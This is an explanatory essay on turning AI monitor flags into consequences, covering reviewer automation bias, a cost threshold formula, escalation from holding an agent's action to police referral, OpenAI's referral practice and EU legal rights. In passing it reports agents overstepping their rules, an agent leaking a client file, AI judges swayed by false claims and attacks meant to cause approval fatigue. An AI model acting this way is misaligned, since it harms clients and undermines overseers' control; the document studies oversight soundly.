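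The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with patients in which physicians' notes showed no detectable sign that the physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments.

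*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports another trial, in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations. But the model was wrong in just 120 of 5,264 observations, so there were few wrong answers to adopt. Twelve observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer, which would be one in ten of the cases where the model erred. When a detector has a precision of 8%, 92% of its flags are wrong, so its reviewers have far more chances to accept a wrong answer.

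The order in which reviewers see information also matters. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of product reviews, found that AI summaries influenced people's ratings more when they came before customers' reviews than after, whereas the customers' reviews had the same influence in either position. This supports asking reviewers for a first verdict before revealing the detector's. The queue should also contain some unflagged emails, because a reviewer who receives only flagged ones knows the detector's verdict in advance.

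Reviewers should eventually see the flag, though, because people misread rules too. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked 30 agent transcripts without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. The researchers traced all three disagreements to the person, who had treated edits to comments and text files as too minor to count, although the written rule covered any edit. A reviewer who sees the detector's verdict after recording their own can catch such a mistake, and the record will show which verdict changed and why.

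Showing reviewers how reliable the detector is may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, calculated from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show whether a figure like "8% of these flags are correct" would help on its own.

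Handing the review to another AI system doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim about an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims can also remove helpful corrections.

The record should also have a field for dissent. In scenes that more than one of Agarwaal and colleagues' reviewers saw, 90% of the product faults that the judge had missed were reported by only one reviewer, compared with 12% of the faults it had flagged. Two reviewers who have both read the flag may agree because of it. A lone objection may be the only evidence of something the detector overlooked, and it is lost if the record keeps only the majority's verdict.

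### When a flag is likely enough to act on

After the review, the firm still has to decide how sure it needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that the flag is true, *W* the cost of acting on a false flag, and *M* the cost of doing nothing about a true one. If the firm acts, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *M*

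which rearranges to

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

Suppose the monitor could check tx-23 before it left the firm. For illustration, assume that delaying a proper email does 1 unit of harm and letting a client's file reach the press does 50. Holding the email is then worthwhile if the chance that the flag is true exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If wrongly closing the employee's account does 200 units of harm, that chance must exceed 200 ÷ 250, or 80%, to justify closing it.

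In the Aegis example, 10 of 130 flags were correct, a precision of nearly 8%. At that precision, the flag alone justifies the hold but falls far short of justifying the closure. Holding all 130 emails would cause losses of 120 from needless delays and prevent losses of 500.

An independent record can change the odds greatly. Suppose the server's log has no matching grant for any of the true flags, and none for 1% of the false ones because the server lost the entry. A missing grant is then 100 times as likely if the flag is true. All ten true flags would lack a grant, but only about one of the 120 false ones would, so a flag with no matching grant has about an 89% probability of being true.

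This result depends on how well the firm keeps the log. If the server lost one grant in ten, a missing grant would be only ten times as likely with a true flag as with a false one, and the probability would reach 45%. The record must also be independent of the detector. A second judge that reads the same transcript is likely to repeat many of the first one's errors. If the monitor had already used the grant log, counting the log again would overstate the evidence.

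The firm shouldn't close the account, even though the flag's 89% passes the threshold for closure. That figure is the probability that the email broke P-7, not that the employee did anything wrong, since the employee may have believed that a chat confirmation was enough. The formula also compares closure only with doing nothing. A hold prevents the same disclosure at a two-hundredth of the cost, so closure makes sense only if the employee would probably cause harm that holds can't stop.

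*M* should include only losses that the action can still prevent, so a hold placed on tx-23 at 16:02, after delivery, would be worthless. The firm suffers from a leak, while the employee suffers from a wrongful closure, so a firm that counts only its own losses will set *W* too low. The firm should write down its estimates before any flag arrives, when it doesn't yet know whose account is at stake.

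### From a held email to a police report

The arithmetic suggests that the harder a consequence is to undo, the better the records it needs. The scale below is a synthesis, and no law, standard or framework prescribes it. Every row assumes that the operator already has the flag record and the text of the rule.

| Consequence | Can the operator undo it? | Minimum further records |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | Yes, by releasing it | The call and its arguments; the time of the hold; a deadline for review |
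| Pause an agent | Mostly, though its work is late | The transcript; evidence of which agent acted; a saved copy of its state |
| Withdraw a model | Yes, but all its users lose it meanwhile | The release that responded; proof of the outcome from a second writer; the detector's validation record; tests that separate the model's part from the harness's |
| Close an account | In part; lost work or income may not return | Proof of the breach from a second writer; evidence of who used the account; a person's verdict and reasons; notice to the holder and a way to appeal |
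| Report a person to an authority | No | The original messages in context; evidence of the specific offence or danger; verdicts from two reviewers; a copy of what the authority received |

Software can impose a hold without human approval, because the evidence threshold is so low that waiting for a person would usually do more harm than a mistaken hold. The records for a hold mainly support the next decision. A reviewer needs the call's arguments to decide whether to release it, and a hold with no deadline may become a permanent block that nobody chose.

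A pause also stops the agent's legitimate work, so the operator needs to know that it has the right agent. In the July attack, agents posted under names they chose themselves. Before the pause, the operator should save the agent's state in case somebody needs to rerun it. The operator also needs to check what the agent is doing, because pausing it halfway through moving a client's files could leave them in two places.

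Withdrawing a model affects people unconnected with the case, and it may not fix anything. If harness version 12 lacked the approval step, a replacement model would send the same email. The operator therefore needs tests that vary one thing at a time, and also a validation record if the argument for withdrawal rests on many flags that nobody has checked individually. A single confirmed, very severe act could justify withdrawing the model sooner, at least while the tests run.

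Closing an account affects a person rather than a system. As with the fourth March email, the name on the account doesn't prove who used it. The account holder can supply facts that no log contains, such as a partner's approval by telephone, so the operator should ask them for an explanation before making the closure final.

A report to an authority comes last because the operator can't withdraw what the authority has read or control what it does next. The records have to separate what the person wrote from what the reviewer predicts. A stored message proves that somebody typed a threat, but it is much harder to establish whether that person intends to carry it out. An officer who receives only the reviewer's conclusion can't examine it.

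### When danger can't wait

An agent may do irreparable damage while a reviewer collects logs, but the actions that work fastest are usually the easiest to reverse. The operator can hold the call or pause the agent at once, copy the relevant records before anything overwrites them, and set a time by which a person must decide. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts follows this pattern, with a 30-minute limit.

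The operator also has to decide what happens if the deadline passes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms have converged on a design in which an agent pauses before consequential actions and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. That is a sensible default for a held email, since the agent loses nothing by waiting, but it suits people much less well. If a suspended account stays closed until somebody finds time to look, a backlog makes a precautionary suspension a penalty. A suspension should therefore lapse at the deadline unless a reviewer gives reasons for extending it.

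However, each hold makes the next a little less useful. The Singapore document describes approval fatigue, in which users who see too many prompts start to approve without looking. It also reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, actions went through without a prompt, in many cases because users had switched prompts off. The cost of 1 in the example applies only while there are few enough holds for someone to read.

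Threats of violence are a harder case, because suspending an account doesn't physically stop anyone from carrying them out. If the harm of a needless police visit is set at 100 and that of a missed mass shooting at 100,000, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.1%. A company that followed it strictly could send the police to nearly a thousand harmless people for every dangerous one. It would be better to use a weak flag to justify having a person read the whole conversation immediately, which takes little effort and often changes the probability a great deal.

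### How OpenAI moves from a flag to a consequence

OpenAI faced this choice in 2025. According to Gizmodo, it then flagged conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm others and passed them to human reviewers, who could alert the police if they judged the threat imminent. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts the usual number of referrals at about 15 to 30 a year. Investigators at the company wanted far more. The legal team argued for users' privacy, and the company pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family.

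Both sides were weighing real harms, and one case shows what can follow a missed referral. OpenAI employees wanted to report a user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described gun violence over several days, but the company's leaders decided against it. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the account the previous June, according to Sam Altman's apology, quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, so it had months to investigate further. The ban, which needed less evidence than a referral, did nothing to protect anyone offline.

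OpenAI now says it would refer the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from April, sets out the stages:

- Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
- Trained staff read the flagged activity with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss the case, act on it or escalate it.
- If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, and the user can appeal.
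- Investigators assess escalated cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police of an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

A user can meet the criteria without mentioning a target, means or time. This flexibility probably catches more real threats, but it makes the criteria harder for an outsider to check. OpenAI doesn't say what reviewers write down, whether they see the classifier's result first, or whether anyone records disagreement.

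OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 26 times the earlier figure. But the earlier figure comes from people inside the company, and Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no baseline. A count of referrals also can't show how many were justified or how many dangerous users the company didn't report.

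Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 to the US clearing house NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. The evidence is also of a different kind, because a stored image can itself be the offence, while a referral over violence depends on predicting what somebody will do. Reviewers still have to establish what an image shows. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that a new classifier ranks images for them. OpenAI says the classifier cuts the number they must examine by 48% while finding about as much abuse, and that its flags are about twice as likely to be correct. These are the same claim, because finding the same amount of abuse in about half as many images roughly doubles the share of flags that are correct.

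In November 2026, OpenAI also introduced a graduated response to requests for such material in ChatGPT. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reports that OpenAI may suspend the account temporarily and email the user the reason, the length of the suspension and an appeal link. It closes an account permanently only after a separate review. This is close to the scale above. Kumari says the suspension lasts 24 hours, but Business Today found no standard period. Users don't regain access while they wait for a decision on an appeal, so a short suspension may well end before anyone has considered the appeal.

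OpenAI also hides the flagged chat from the user's history, and the user can't reopen it. There are good reasons to remove such a conversation, but a user who believes the classifier misread a question about a news report, for example, has to argue the appeal from memory. OpenAI could keep a sealed copy for the appeal reviewer and let the user identify the disputed message by a reference number.

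For other violations, the promise of an explanation is weaker. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), the Italian edition of its moderation page, says the company "may" notify users with details and reasons, but that it will reverse an action if an appeal succeeds.

### What EU law owes the person affected

The EU's Digital Services Act turns that "may" into a duty for services within its scope. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes a user's content or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms must give a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to cover:

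- the restriction and how long it lasts;
- the facts and circumstances behind it;
- any use of automated means to detect the content or reach the decision;
- the legal or contractual rule, and why the content breaks it;
- the ways to seek redress.

A platform that kept a flag record and a review record could fill in most of this directly from them. Without those records, it has to write something generic, as many platforms do. But Article 17 doesn't entitle the user to the log, the detector's version or its error rate, so the user is told what the platform concluded but isn't given the means to test it.

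Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to an online platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, which the platform may not make solely by automated means. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users have appealed internally. That implies some 50 million wrong or unsustainable decisions, but 30% isn't the platforms' overall error rate, because people presumably appeal when they think they have a case.

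Users can also take disputes to outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and decided more than 10,000, according to RTÉ. Its main difficulty is getting evidence. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of account suspensions, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content the centre needs to review their decisions.

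Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that, in its first months, the centre ruled for the user when a platform sent nothing. This rightly puts the burden on the platform, which made the accusation and controls the records. But the Act doesn't make such rulings binding, so a platform can withhold the evidence, lose the case, and leave the account closed.

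The General Data Protection Regulation also covers decisions outside online platforms. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

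Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. A firm that lets staff confirm flags in a few seconds each could still fall under Article 22. Its best evidence against this is a review record showing that the reviewer opened the logs and sometimes disagreed with the flags.

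These rights have large gaps. Article 20 applies only to platforms that spread users' content to the public, and it exempts small companies. It is less clear how far the Act covers private conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI included terminated ChatGPT accounts in its 2024 report under the Act, but that doesn't give users a right to complain under Article 20. A referral to the police isn't a restriction on an account, so Article 17 doesn't require the company to explain it to the person concerned. Withdrawing a model usually involves no decision about an individual.

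The Digital Services Act gives the employee in the March case no rights because the law firm isn't a platform. Article 22 of the GDPR would help only if the firm disciplined the employee based on the monitor's output alone. The client whose file went to the press never used the agent and receives no flag, verdict or statement of reasons. Data protection law may require the firm to tell the client about the leak, but the client needs more information to challenge the firm's account. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that people in this position should at least be told what action involved them, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to seek a correction. The firm could supply all four from the records on tx-23 without disclosing the rest of the transcript.
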